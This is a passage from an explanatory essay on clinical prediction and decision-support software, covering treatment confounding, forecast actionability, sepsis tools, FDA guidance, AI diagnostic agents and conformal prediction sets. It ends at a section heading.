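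Developers can instead make the treatment one of the model's inputs and let the doctor switch it between "yes" and "no". Van Geloven and colleagues try this with PREDICT, a model built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the predicted risk to 11%.

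It would be dangerous to conclude that she should stop taking them. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, and the model has no input for that history, so it attributes some of the condition's danger to the drugs. This is confounding, in which something that affects both the treatment and the outcome distorts the comparison between treated and untreated people.

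The remaining approach is to use only treated patients or only untreated ones. A review looked at 58 studies that predicted how patients would do on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood. Every study included only patients who had been put on ECMO, but eleven aimed to help doctors decide who should start it. The data left out patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable, and a doctor making this decision will see such patients.

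Extra inputs can also hide an effect. A British study of more than 17 million adults seemed to show that smokers were less likely than other people to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so its estimate for smoking left out part of the harm. The researchers warned against reading the estimate as cause and effect, but France nearly left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

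Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to predict risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. Sometimes one of these risks is enough to decide on. If Carla's risk without treatment is very low, there is little reason to treat her, and if another patient would almost certainly die even with treatment, the doctor may decide against treatment. But the developer has to know which risk the model predicts.

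### What a perfect forecast is worth

Some problems with forecasts would remain even with better data on treatment. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) ask in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* how useful a forecast would be if it were always right.

In their simplest model, a good outcome requires two conditions. Suppose a student returns to college for a second year only if she has enough time to study and understands calculus. Each condition fails independently with probability 0.25. For each student, the college can fix one condition or do nothing. Financial aid gives a student time to study by letting her give up a job, and tutoring teaches her calculus. A returning student is worth 1 to the college, and either fix costs 0.4.

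Among 1,600 students, 900 have both conditions, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only calculus and 100 lack both. The college can help the 600 who lack one thing, if it knows which. This table compares three pieces of information it might have:

| What the college knows about each student | Students it helps | Extra students who return | Cost | Net gain | Net gain per student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
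| Whether the student will leave | 700 | 300 | 280 | 20 | 0.0125 |
| Whether the student lacks time | 400 | 300 | 160 | 140 | 0.0875 |
| Whether calculus alone is at fault | 300 | 300 | 120 | 180 | 0.1125 |

A perfect forecast identifies all 700 students who will leave, but not what each of them needs. If the college tutors all 700 in calculus, 300 return and 400 get tutoring that changes nothing. Giving all 700 financial aid instead would also bring back 300.

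If the college knows only which students lack time, it gives aid to those 400 students, and 300 of them return. It does nothing for the other 1,200, because only a quarter of them lack calculus and tutoring costs 0.4. If it instead knows only which students have calculus as their sole problem, tutoring works for every student who gets it.

With p for the probability that a condition fails, q for 1 − p and c for the cost, the three values are:

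- perfect forecast: pq − (1 − q²)c = 0.1875 − 0.4375 × 0.4 = 0.0125
- state of one condition: pq − pc = 0.1875 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.0875
- one named condition alone at fault: pq(1 − c) = 0.1875 × 0.6 = 0.1125

The three rank in the opposite order by predictive accuracy. Knowing only whether each student lacked time would be enough to predict correctly who would return in 81% of cases, and knowing only whether calculus alone was at fault would be enough in 75%. A college that chose its measurements by accuracy would therefore choose the least useful one. If a repair cost more than about 0.43, even the perfect forecast would be worth nothing.

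Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of conditions that are each good or bad, however they combine to produce the outcome. Some other signal is always more useful than a perfect forecast, unless a single action, which they call a sufficient action, would produce a good outcome for everybody.

The proof starts with whatever action the college would choose for students with a bad forecast, then replaces the forecast with a signal that picks out only the students whom this action would help. The college gains just as many students without treating the rest. In the example, it avoids 400 useless repairs at 0.4 each, which saves 160 and raises the net gain from 20 to 180. A related proof shows that combining the forecast with other measurements seldom helps. If the forecast still affects the decision, some other signal could usually replace it and do better.

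The exception covers some important cases. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a Los Angeles project that predicts who will become homeless and offers those people a sizeable payment to spend on whatever they need most. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, the project only has to identify who would become homeless without it. Sending an ambulance to a cardiac arrest is similar, since the right response is already clear.

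The theorem shows that a better signal exists, but not that anyone can measure it. It also assumes that the college already knows how the conditions produce the outcome. But such signals do exist in medicine. Liu, Barocas and colleagues mention the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which points directly to a treatment, whereas a cough could come from COVID-19 or a cold.

Evidence from education is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out suggests that the system had little or no effect. But the Georgia programme also gave students advice, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from better information.

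### Naming the treatment on a hospital ward

Ward alerts such as those from DeepCARS have the same weakness as the college's forecast. Pulick and colleagues trained models to suggest which of ten treatments a patient needs when eCART, an American warning score, becomes high.

A model trained to match the treatments in hospital records can learn to repeat doctors' mistakes. Suppose that doctors on a ward often overlook infections in patients without a fever. The records would show that these patients got no antibiotics, so the model would learn not to recommend any, and it could score very well by doing so.

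To avoid this, trained reviewers read the charts of about 4,000 patients with a high score at four American health systems. They judged 2,480 of the alerts to be genuine, and for each one they recorded the treatments that would count as lifesaving, whether or not the patient had received them. The reviewers could read notes written after the alert, including test results and how the patient responded, but the models could use only vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts such as age from before the alert.

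The researchers trained several types of model on 1,858 patients from three of the health systems and tested them on 622 from the fourth. The AUCs below are averages across the types of model:

| Treatment | Test patients who needed it | Share who had it in the 48 hours before the alert | AUC, all test patients | AUC, patients not yet treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antiarrhythmics (for an abnormal heart rhythm) | 111 | 77% | 0.866 | 0.822 |
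| Blood transfusion | 60 | 30% | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| Antimicrobials (mostly antibiotics) | 300 | 67% | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Rapid intravenous fluids | 231 | 39% | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Diuretics (to remove excess fluid) | 93 | 57% | 0.701 | 0.669 |
| Vasoactive drugs (to support blood pressure) | 49 | 8% | 0.669 | 0.666 |
| Anticoagulants (to prevent clots) | 36 | 64% | 0.660 | 0.585 |

The models did best where the answer is clear from the vital signs. An abnormal heart rhythm usually shows in the pulse, but a doctor may need a chest X-ray to see that a patient has too much fluid, and the models had no images.

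The last column is the fairer test, because a recommendation is most useful before treatment starts. The drop for anticoagulants is probably due to a shortcut. The anticoagulant heparin changes the result of a clotting test that was among the models' inputs, so the models could partly detect who was already being treated. Without that information, they did little better than chance.

The results for fluids and diuretics are the most worrying. These treatments have nearly opposite effects, and giving the wrong one can make a patient worse, yet the models were mediocre at recognizing the need for either. Pulick and colleagues left weighing the harm of wrong recommendations to later work.

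The test also left out the false alarms. Reviewers had rejected 38% of the original alerts, for example because a patient's pulse had jumped on getting out of bed. In use, the software would have to handle these patients too and could recommend treatment for someone who needs none.

Even a perfect model of this kind would reproduce the reviewers' opinions of what each patient needed, not predict treatment effects. Those opinions are probably better than a record of what doctors did, but nearly all the patients had received the recommended treatment at some point, and knowing this may have influenced the reviewers. Nobody has yet tested whether the recommendations lead to faster treatment or help patients.

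### Choosing patients by estimated benefit

When there is only one treatment, researchers can rank people by how much it is likely to help them. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese adults, compares two ways of deciding who should be offered statins. One offers them to people whose risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%, and the other to people whose risk would fall by at least 3.8 percentage points if they took them.

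The two rules select different people. Among those aged 40 to 60, these were the averages for people who qualified under only one of them:

| | Qualify by benefit only | Qualify by risk only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LDL ("bad") cholesterol, mmol/L | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 145 | 165 |

This makes medical sense because statins lower cholesterol, which is higher in the first group, while people in the second group may need blood pressure treatment more. But no patients got statins under either rule, so the study cannot show that the benefit rule prevents more disease.

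*Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* describes a model that sorted patients with this kidney disease into thirds by their predicted benefit from steroids. In both groups of patients studied, the estimated benefit was largest in the top third. This suggests that the model can identify which patients would benefit more, though again nobody used it to decide who got steroids.

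The most direct test would randomly assign clinics to choose patients by risk or by benefit, and compare the patients' outcomes. The recent studies described here instead calculate what a rule would have done, or look for differences between patients who have already been treated.

Ranking patients by risk is often a reasonable substitute for ranking them by benefit. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, the risk of a patient at 40% falls by 10 percentage points and that of a patient at 8% falls by two, so the two rankings match. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* reanalyses a large stroke trial by patients' risk at the start, and argues that this gives a better view of benefits and harms than the trial's overall result.

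But high-risk patients don't benefit from a treatment that doesn't work, and some treatments address only one cause of the risk. *Impact of baseline risk of death or hospitalization on effectiveness of revascularization* examines a trial of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries in patients with weak hearts. Patients' six-year risk of death or hospital admission for heart failure ranged from below 51% to above 76%, yet the trial gave no statistical evidence that the procedure worked better or worse at higher risk (p = 0.21). Tests like this easily miss real differences, so the result doesn't prove that everyone responds alike.

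### Why effects are harder to estimate and check

Predicting risk requires one outcome per patient, and hospitals have millions of those. A treatment effect is the difference between that outcome and the one the patient would have had if treated differently, which hospitals cannot record because it did not happen.

Measuring how a drug's effect differs between groups can take far more patients than measuring how their risk differs. Suppose a trial randomly gives 1,000 patients either a drug or a placebo. Half are old, with a risk of about 30%, and half are young, with a risk of about 10%. The trial measures this 20-point gap with a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 2.5 points. Now suppose the drug's effect is five points larger in old patients. To detect this, the researchers have to split each age group into treated and untreated patients, which doubles the standard error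 to about five points, as large as the difference they are looking for. Measuring that difference as reliably as the gap in risk would take about 64 times as many patients.

Searching many groups for a difference makes the problem worse, because some groups will seem to benefit by chance. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that most trial reports still compare one pair of groups at a time, such as men and women, although guidelines have long warned that this approach produces false findings and misses real ones.

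*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that giving help to people at high risk usually did more good than giving it out at random, but that real datasets could be too small to predict who would benefit most. In simulations with more accurate estimates of the effects, choosing people by expected benefit gave better results than choosing them by risk, even with some confounding, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping people at high risk, however little they gained.

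That preference is sometimes reasonable. A city may give housing to the people in most danger on the street because it thinks they have the strongest claim, even if others would gain more. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept such reasons but want officials to state them openly instead of assuming that the neediest people also benefit most. They analyzed supervised release before trial in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Supervision appeared to increase court attendance more among white defendants than among Black or Hispanic ones, so choosing people by estimated benefit would change who ends up under electronic monitoring.

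The estimates are also hard to check. A hospital can compare a predicted 20% risk with what happens to similar patients, but it never sees the same patient both with and without the drug. In a randomized trial, researchers can group patients by predicted benefit and see whether outcomes differ most between treated and untreated patients in the group expected to benefit most. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* develops such measures for outcomes like time to death. With ordinary records, researchers must first adjust for confounding, and if the adjustment misses the same hidden cause that the model missed, a harmful recommendation can pass the check.

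For the woman on blood pressure drugs, 15% may be quite an accurate forecast for patients like her under current care. But software that subtracted 11% from it and recommended stopping the drugs could cause a stroke. Randomized trials avoid this kind of confounding, though they are often small and leave out many of the patients doctors treat.

### When a recommendation changes the decision

Accurate advice helps only if it changes what someone does. For a single patient, the value of a recommendation is roughly

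(chance of treatment with the advice − chance without it) × treatment effect

Suppose a drug would lower Ben's risk by 15 points, but his doctor is already 95% likely to prescribe it. Advice that made the prescription certain would lower his expected risk by 0.75 points. For another patient, the drug would lower the risk by only eight points, but advice would raise the chance of a prescription from 20% to 70%, lowering the expected risk by four points. The software would therefore do more good by advising the doctor about the second patient, even though the drug itself would help that patient less.

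By this measure, the ward models are not always strongest where doctors need them. They were best at recognizing who needed antiarrhythmics, but 77% of those patients had already received them. They were poor at recognizing who needed vasoactive drugs, which hardly anyone had yet received. Transfusions look more promising, since the models did well and only 30% of the patients who needed one had already received it.

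Whether people will follow a tool's recommendations is hard to predict. The caseworkers in the jobseekers' trial largely ignored recommendations based on estimated treatment effects, whereas the Swedish dispatchers followed their tool's choice most of the time. Hospital staff could therefore ignore good recommendations, so that patients get no benefit, or follow bad ones and cause a lot of harm.

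A recommendation probably influences a doctor more than a score does. A doctor who sees a score of 96 still has to find out what is wrong, and may discover fluid in the lungs. A doctor who sees a message to give more fluid may skip that step. This is the strongest reason to demand better evidence for recommendations than for scores, although a score may achieve nothing if the doctor can't tell from it what to do.

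Designers can also involve the patient. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing antidepressants. The tool combines predictions from trial data and health records with what patients and clinicians say about side effects, then produces a ranked list for them to discuss. Asking about side effects makes sense because a drug won't help patients who stop taking it. The project's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, describes a planned randomized trial that will compare the tool with usual care and measure whether patients keep taking their medicine and whether they improve.

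### The American rules

In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on which decision support software it regulates as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a law of 2016 that exempts some software for health professionals. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind found in patient records and guidelines.
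3. It supports or recommends a decision without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

Under the FDA's reasoning, a list of treatment options can meet the third condition, but a risk score or a single specific recommendation does not. However, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The previous guidance, from 2022, offered this leniency only to software that gave more than one recommendation, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

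Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, give pairs of examples:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA keeps its oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| A specific antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same advice, also using spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
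| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| One recommended course of care for chronic low back pain | The same for back pain after an accident |

Urgency matters because of automation bias. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis of a recommendation, so is more likely to follow bad advice or overlook something the software did not mention. By this logic, a 24-hour cardiac arrest score, the ward treatment models and a sepsis alarm would all remain devices.

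This is a sensible way to limit over-reliance, but it does little to address the difference between risk and benefit. The full text, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, underlying data and validation results. It doesn't recommend stating which treatments a predicted risk assumes, which van Geloven and colleagues consider essential. A cardiovascular score with the same flaw as QRISK3 could therefore meet all these recommendations and still mislead a doctor about who needs a statin.

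## A sepsis tool redesigned around the steps of diagnosis

Risk scores and treatment recommendations both address the final decision about a patient, but software could also help earlier, while staff are still working out what is wrong. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked clinicians what they thought of their existing sepsis score, then designed a sepsis tool to help at this earlier stage.

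### Why diagnosing sepsis takes several steps

Nearly 49 million people a year develop sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and about 11 million die. A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours, so doctors often have to act before they have the result.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and confusion. The doctor suspects sepsis, but a milder infection or a reaction to a drug could also explain her symptoms. The doctor orders a white blood cell count and a test for lactate, which builds up when organs get too little oxygen. While they wait for the results, a nurse watches her blood pressure. High lactate would make sepsis more likely, and a normal result would make the other explanations more plausible. The doctor can then start antibiotics,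 order more tests or wait to see how the illness develops, and may repeat this cycle of testing and reassessment several times.

Zhang and colleagues divide diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding what to do. A conventional sepsis score addresses only the last step.

### What clinicians disliked about their sepsis score

The researchers interviewed five doctors and one nurse from the same American hospital. The six clinicians worked in emergency care, intensive care or internal medicine and had 4 to 17 years' experience. All had used the sepsis score and alerts in Epic's electronic record system, but they were all ignoring them by the time of the interviews.

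One complaint was that the alerts came too late. An emergency doctor said that relying on them would put the department three or four hours behind, because a new patient's record contains little for the software to analyse. Sometimes the alert appeared after a doctor had recorded sepsis and ordered antibiotics, and staff still had to respond to it. Such an alert could count as a success in an accuracy study if it came before the time the researchers chose as the start of sepsis.

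The clinicians also found the score hard to interpret. They couldn't see why an obvious case sometimes scored lower than a doubtful one. The software showed how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six knew where to find this. Five said they ignored the score while making a diagnosis because they didn't know what it was for or what to do next. One clinician doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision, but would have welcomed a simple reminder to consider sepsis.

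Zhang and colleagues conclude that the basic mistake was to aim the software at the final decision. Doctors regard that decision as their own job, so the software felt like a competitor. This is plausible, but the score was also late and often wrong, which would be reason enough to ignore it. Three of the clinicians asked for an earlier prediction, though one of them doubted that a more accurate model would help, because staff already didn't understand the one they had.

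### How the prototype chooses a test

The redesigned prototype, SepsisLab, shows a graph of the patient's sepsis risk so far and its projected course over the next four hours. A shaded band around the line shows the uncertainty. A list next to the graph gives up to five laboratory tests that the patient has not had, ranked by how much each would narrow the band. A doctor can select a test and see how its result might change the forecast before ordering it. The graph updates when the real result arrives.

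To draw the band, the software fills in the missing test results with plausible values, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. The more the calculated risks vary, the wider the band. To rank a test, it simulates 500 possible results, measures how much the calculated risk would still vary after each, and takes the average.

Suppose that a patient lacks only two results, each equally likely to be normal or high, and that the model would give these risks:

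| | White cell count normal | White cell count high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate normal | 10% | 30% |
| Lactate high | 60% | 80% |

The standard deviation of the four risks is about 27 percentage points. Learning the white cell count would reduce it to 25 and learning the lactate level would reduce it to 10, so the software would rank the lactate test first.

In a test on past hospital records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 without laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. With only the 9.6% of results that the software selected, its AUC was 0.89. However, the software could select only from tests that doctors had already decided to order.

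A narrower band does not always lead to a better decision. If the doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 5%, every cell in the table leads to the same treatment, and waiting for the lactate result only delays it. If the doctor would treat only above 50%, the lactate result determines whether to treat. The ranking doesn't account for the doctor's treatment threshold. The band also reflects only the uncertainty from missing results, so it can be narrow even when the model is wrong.

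The best test to suggest may also depend on who will interpret it. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tests whose correct weights in a diagnosis are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, greatly overrating the most informative test. If the results are independent and on a standard scale, the average squared error increases by the square of the doctor's mistake about the weight for each test used, and by the square of the correct weight for each test left out.

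| Tests the doctor uses | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.14 |
| The most informative test only | 0.30 |
| The other two | 0.0925 |
| All three | 0.2525 |

The most informative test makes this doctor less accurate than no test, but a doctor who never uses it won't learn to read it. If one use is enough to learn the correct weight, using all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. Using only the other two gives 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that, so using all three has the lower total error by the third patient. Noti and colleagues suggest that software should work with the doctor's existing knowledge in an emergency and leave teaching for less urgent cases. SepsisLab reduces the problem of misread tests by updating its own forecast with each result, but the doctor still has to decide how far to trust that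 forecast.

### Clinicians liked it, but did it help?

Zhang and colleagues loaded the prototype with data from ten past patients, five of whom had sepsis, and showed it to the same six clinicians in sessions of about half an hour. All six liked the projected course of risk and the test suggestions. One doctor said he would happily order whatever tests the model needed. His willingness is promising for a tool meant to prompt action, but automation bias could lead to unnecessary tests as easily as to wrong diagnoses. Some clinicians doubted that such a complex model would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once.

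The evaluation cannot show whether SepsisLab makes diagnosis faster or more accurate, or whether it helps patients. The prototype was not connected to the hospital's record system, and the researchers did not score any diagnoses or compare it with another tool. They also recruited the clinicians through colleagues and contacts, then asked them to judge a design that drew on their own complaints, so favorable feedback was likely.

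Clinicians' approval of a tool can also be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested another tool that shows how a patient's risk develops. Clinicians, especially junior ones, found this feature very useful. Diagnostic accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The three junior clinicians scored lower with the tool (60%) than without it (73%). Three people are far too few to show harm, but their results don't support their favorable opinion of the feature.

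Clinicians at other hospitals also want help with reasoning. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals, where an early warning score triggers strict rules about whom to call. Nurses in particular wanted models that encourage critical thinking and further investigation instead of prescribing a fixed response.

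Clinicians wanted different kinds of help, though. The doctors would have preferred a probability to an arbitrary score, while nurses cared more about advice on how to respond. Blythe and colleagues also recommend that software avoid suggesting a diagnosis before someone has examined the patient, which conflicts with the American clinician's wish for a reminder about sepsis. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor may need a different screen from a doctor choosing a test.

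### Giving evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more general way to support reasoning, called evaluative AI. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending an answer.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The screen shows that the lesion's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and its occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. The doctor can then check the other two diagnoses in the same way.

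Miller argues that a single recommendation encourages people to fixate on one answer. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated did badly and those who just kept an open mind did little better. Trainees who quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

He also acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. Decisions about sepsis fit this description poorly. One of the emergency doctors Zhang and colleagues interviewed counted more than 20 interruptions an hour.

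Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price category h with

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | h) / P(feature | not h)]

If a new roof were three times as common among expensive houses as among others, the ratio would be 3 and the weight would be positive. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the category.

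Each participant judged 12 houses, and the researchers had chosen these so that the model was wrong about six of them. The error score in the table penalizes confident mistakes most, and lower is better:

| What participants saw | Same answer as the model when it was wrong | Different answer when it was right | Error score | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.290 | 17.9 |
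| That evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.295 | 18.6 |
| Evidence for and against all three categories, with no answer | 53% | 24% | 0.267 | 18.1 |

Participants who saw evidence about every category made better judgments than the other two groups, and took no longer. But evidence can still mislead. In a smaller follow-up, one house's features all suggested a medium price, and every participant in the all-evidence group chose medium when the correct answer was high.

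The advantage also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the answer, showing all the evidence prevented at most 21 mistakes per 100 cases in which the model was wrong, and caused about 7 per 100 cases in which it was right. If those rates held, showing the answer would lead to more correct decisions with any model that was right more than about 76% of the time. The experiment's model was right half the time, which made the test unusually favourable to evaluative AI.

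### Making people answer first

Another way to make people think is to ask for their judgment before they see the machine's. Buçinca and co-authors tested this in 2021, along with other prompts designed to interrupt automatic agreement. According to Miller, the prompts slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the most effective prompts were often the ones that frustrated users.

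*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such prompts failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The prompts were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether it matters when doctors see the AI's analysis. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own, and could revise their answers.

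| Who answered | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing it | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI helped both groups, though some of the improvement in the group that answered first may have come from looking at the case a second time. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well overall, and scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, it took about a minute and a half longer. Nearly all the doctors in both groups enjoyed using the tool, unlike the participants in 2021, but these doctors had volunteered for a study of AI.

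The trial also revealed a flaw in asking the doctor first. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the software together with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis then tended to match them. It included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% in the other group. The obvious remedy is to complete the AI's analysis before the software receives the doctor's answer.

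### Software that carries out the whole sequence

SepsisLab, evaluative AI and prompts to answer first all leave most of the reasoning to the clinician. Newer systems can go through the steps of diagnosis themselves. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents to act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and choose one.

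In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36%, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on more ordinary emergency cases, 1.7 times the physicians' rate. Microsoft also said the system's costs were between a third and a half of the physicians'.

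The comparison is fairer than the one Microsoft published earlier. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 doctors in that test solved 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). The doctors in the new study had access to references, which probably helped them, but they remained far behind.

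Specialists, who would normally handle such hard cases, did not take part. The study used simulations, so it cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital. *Science* had already published a test with real emergency records in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, might have caused heart inflammation.

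These results weaken the case for keeping the human as the main reasoner. If doctors and the system made unrelated mistakes on the hard cases, only the doctor would be right in about 6 cases out of 100, and only the system in about 53. A doctor who saw the system's answers would have to settle about 90% of these disagreements correctly to do better than the system alone. Hiding the answer to protect the doctor's independence could easily lose most of the system's advantage. The system's 83% accuracy is also above the 76% break-even point from the house-price experiment, though doctors may respond differently from members of the public judging houses.

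But diagnosing a real patient also involves collecting the history and test results that a simulated case already includes. A nurse or doctor has to notice that the patient is confused, find out when the fever began, and enter this in the record. Software that carries out the diagnosis would still depend on them, and might prompt a nurse to check something at the bedside, just as SepsisLab suggests a blood test. The clinician's main role would then be to observe the patient, with the software doing more of the reasoning.

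A doctor also has to decide when to stop investigating. In sepsis, the right diagnosis may come too late, so a patient may need antibiotics while several explanations are still possible. The Microsoft study measured diagnostic accuracy and the cost of tests, which don't show whether a system would start treatment in time.

It may still be better to leave the reasoning to doctors, because they may catch errors that the software misses and they have to answer for the decision. But their dislike of a competing machine is a weak reason if patients would do better with its answer. A useful trial of SepsisLab would therefore compare it with both the old Epic score and a system that orders tests and gives its own diagnosis, and would measure time to the right treatment and deaths.

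## Giving the human a short list of possible answers

People often do worse with a good model's answer than the model would do alone, partly because they can't tell when to trust it. A prediction set is meant to avoid this problem. It is a short list of possible answers, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. In the strict version, the person must choose from the list, so they don't have to judge when to overrule the model. Gomez Rodriguez, in *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, describes the aim as simplifying the task instead of solving it. The list may have one answer for an easy case and four for a hard one.

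### Building a list step by step

The usual way to make these lists is conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model that scores the possible answers. Suppose a model gives probabilities for four causes of breathlessness: pneumonia, heart failure, a blood clot in the lung, and asthma, and a hospital wants lists that contain the true cause for 80% of patients.

It starts with nine past patients whose true cause is known and whose records the developers did not use for training. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause. A high score means the model did badly.

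| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability given to the true cause | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

With m held-out cases and a target rate of 1 − α, the cut-off is the score in position

(m + 1)(1 − α)

counting from the lowest and rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.75. A cause goes on the list if its own score is 0.75 or less, which means that the model gives it a probability of at least 25%.

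For a new patient, the model gives a 46% probability of pneumonia, 31% of heart failure, 17% of a blood clot and 6% of asthma. The short list for her contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The method works because the score of the new patient's true cause is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked, provided she comes from the same population as the other nine. The score therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight, which puts the true cause on her list. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces longer lists. In general, the chance that the list includes the true cause lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1), according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024).

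A higher target makes the list longer:

| Target | Cut-off | Lowest probability allowed | The new patient's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.60 | 40% | Pneumonia |
| 80% | 0.75 | 25% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| 90% | 0.92 | 8% | Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot |

A 95% target would need a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the hospital would have to list all four causes for everyone. The hospital needs at least 19 held-out cases before a 95% list can leave out any cause.

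### What the guarantee covers

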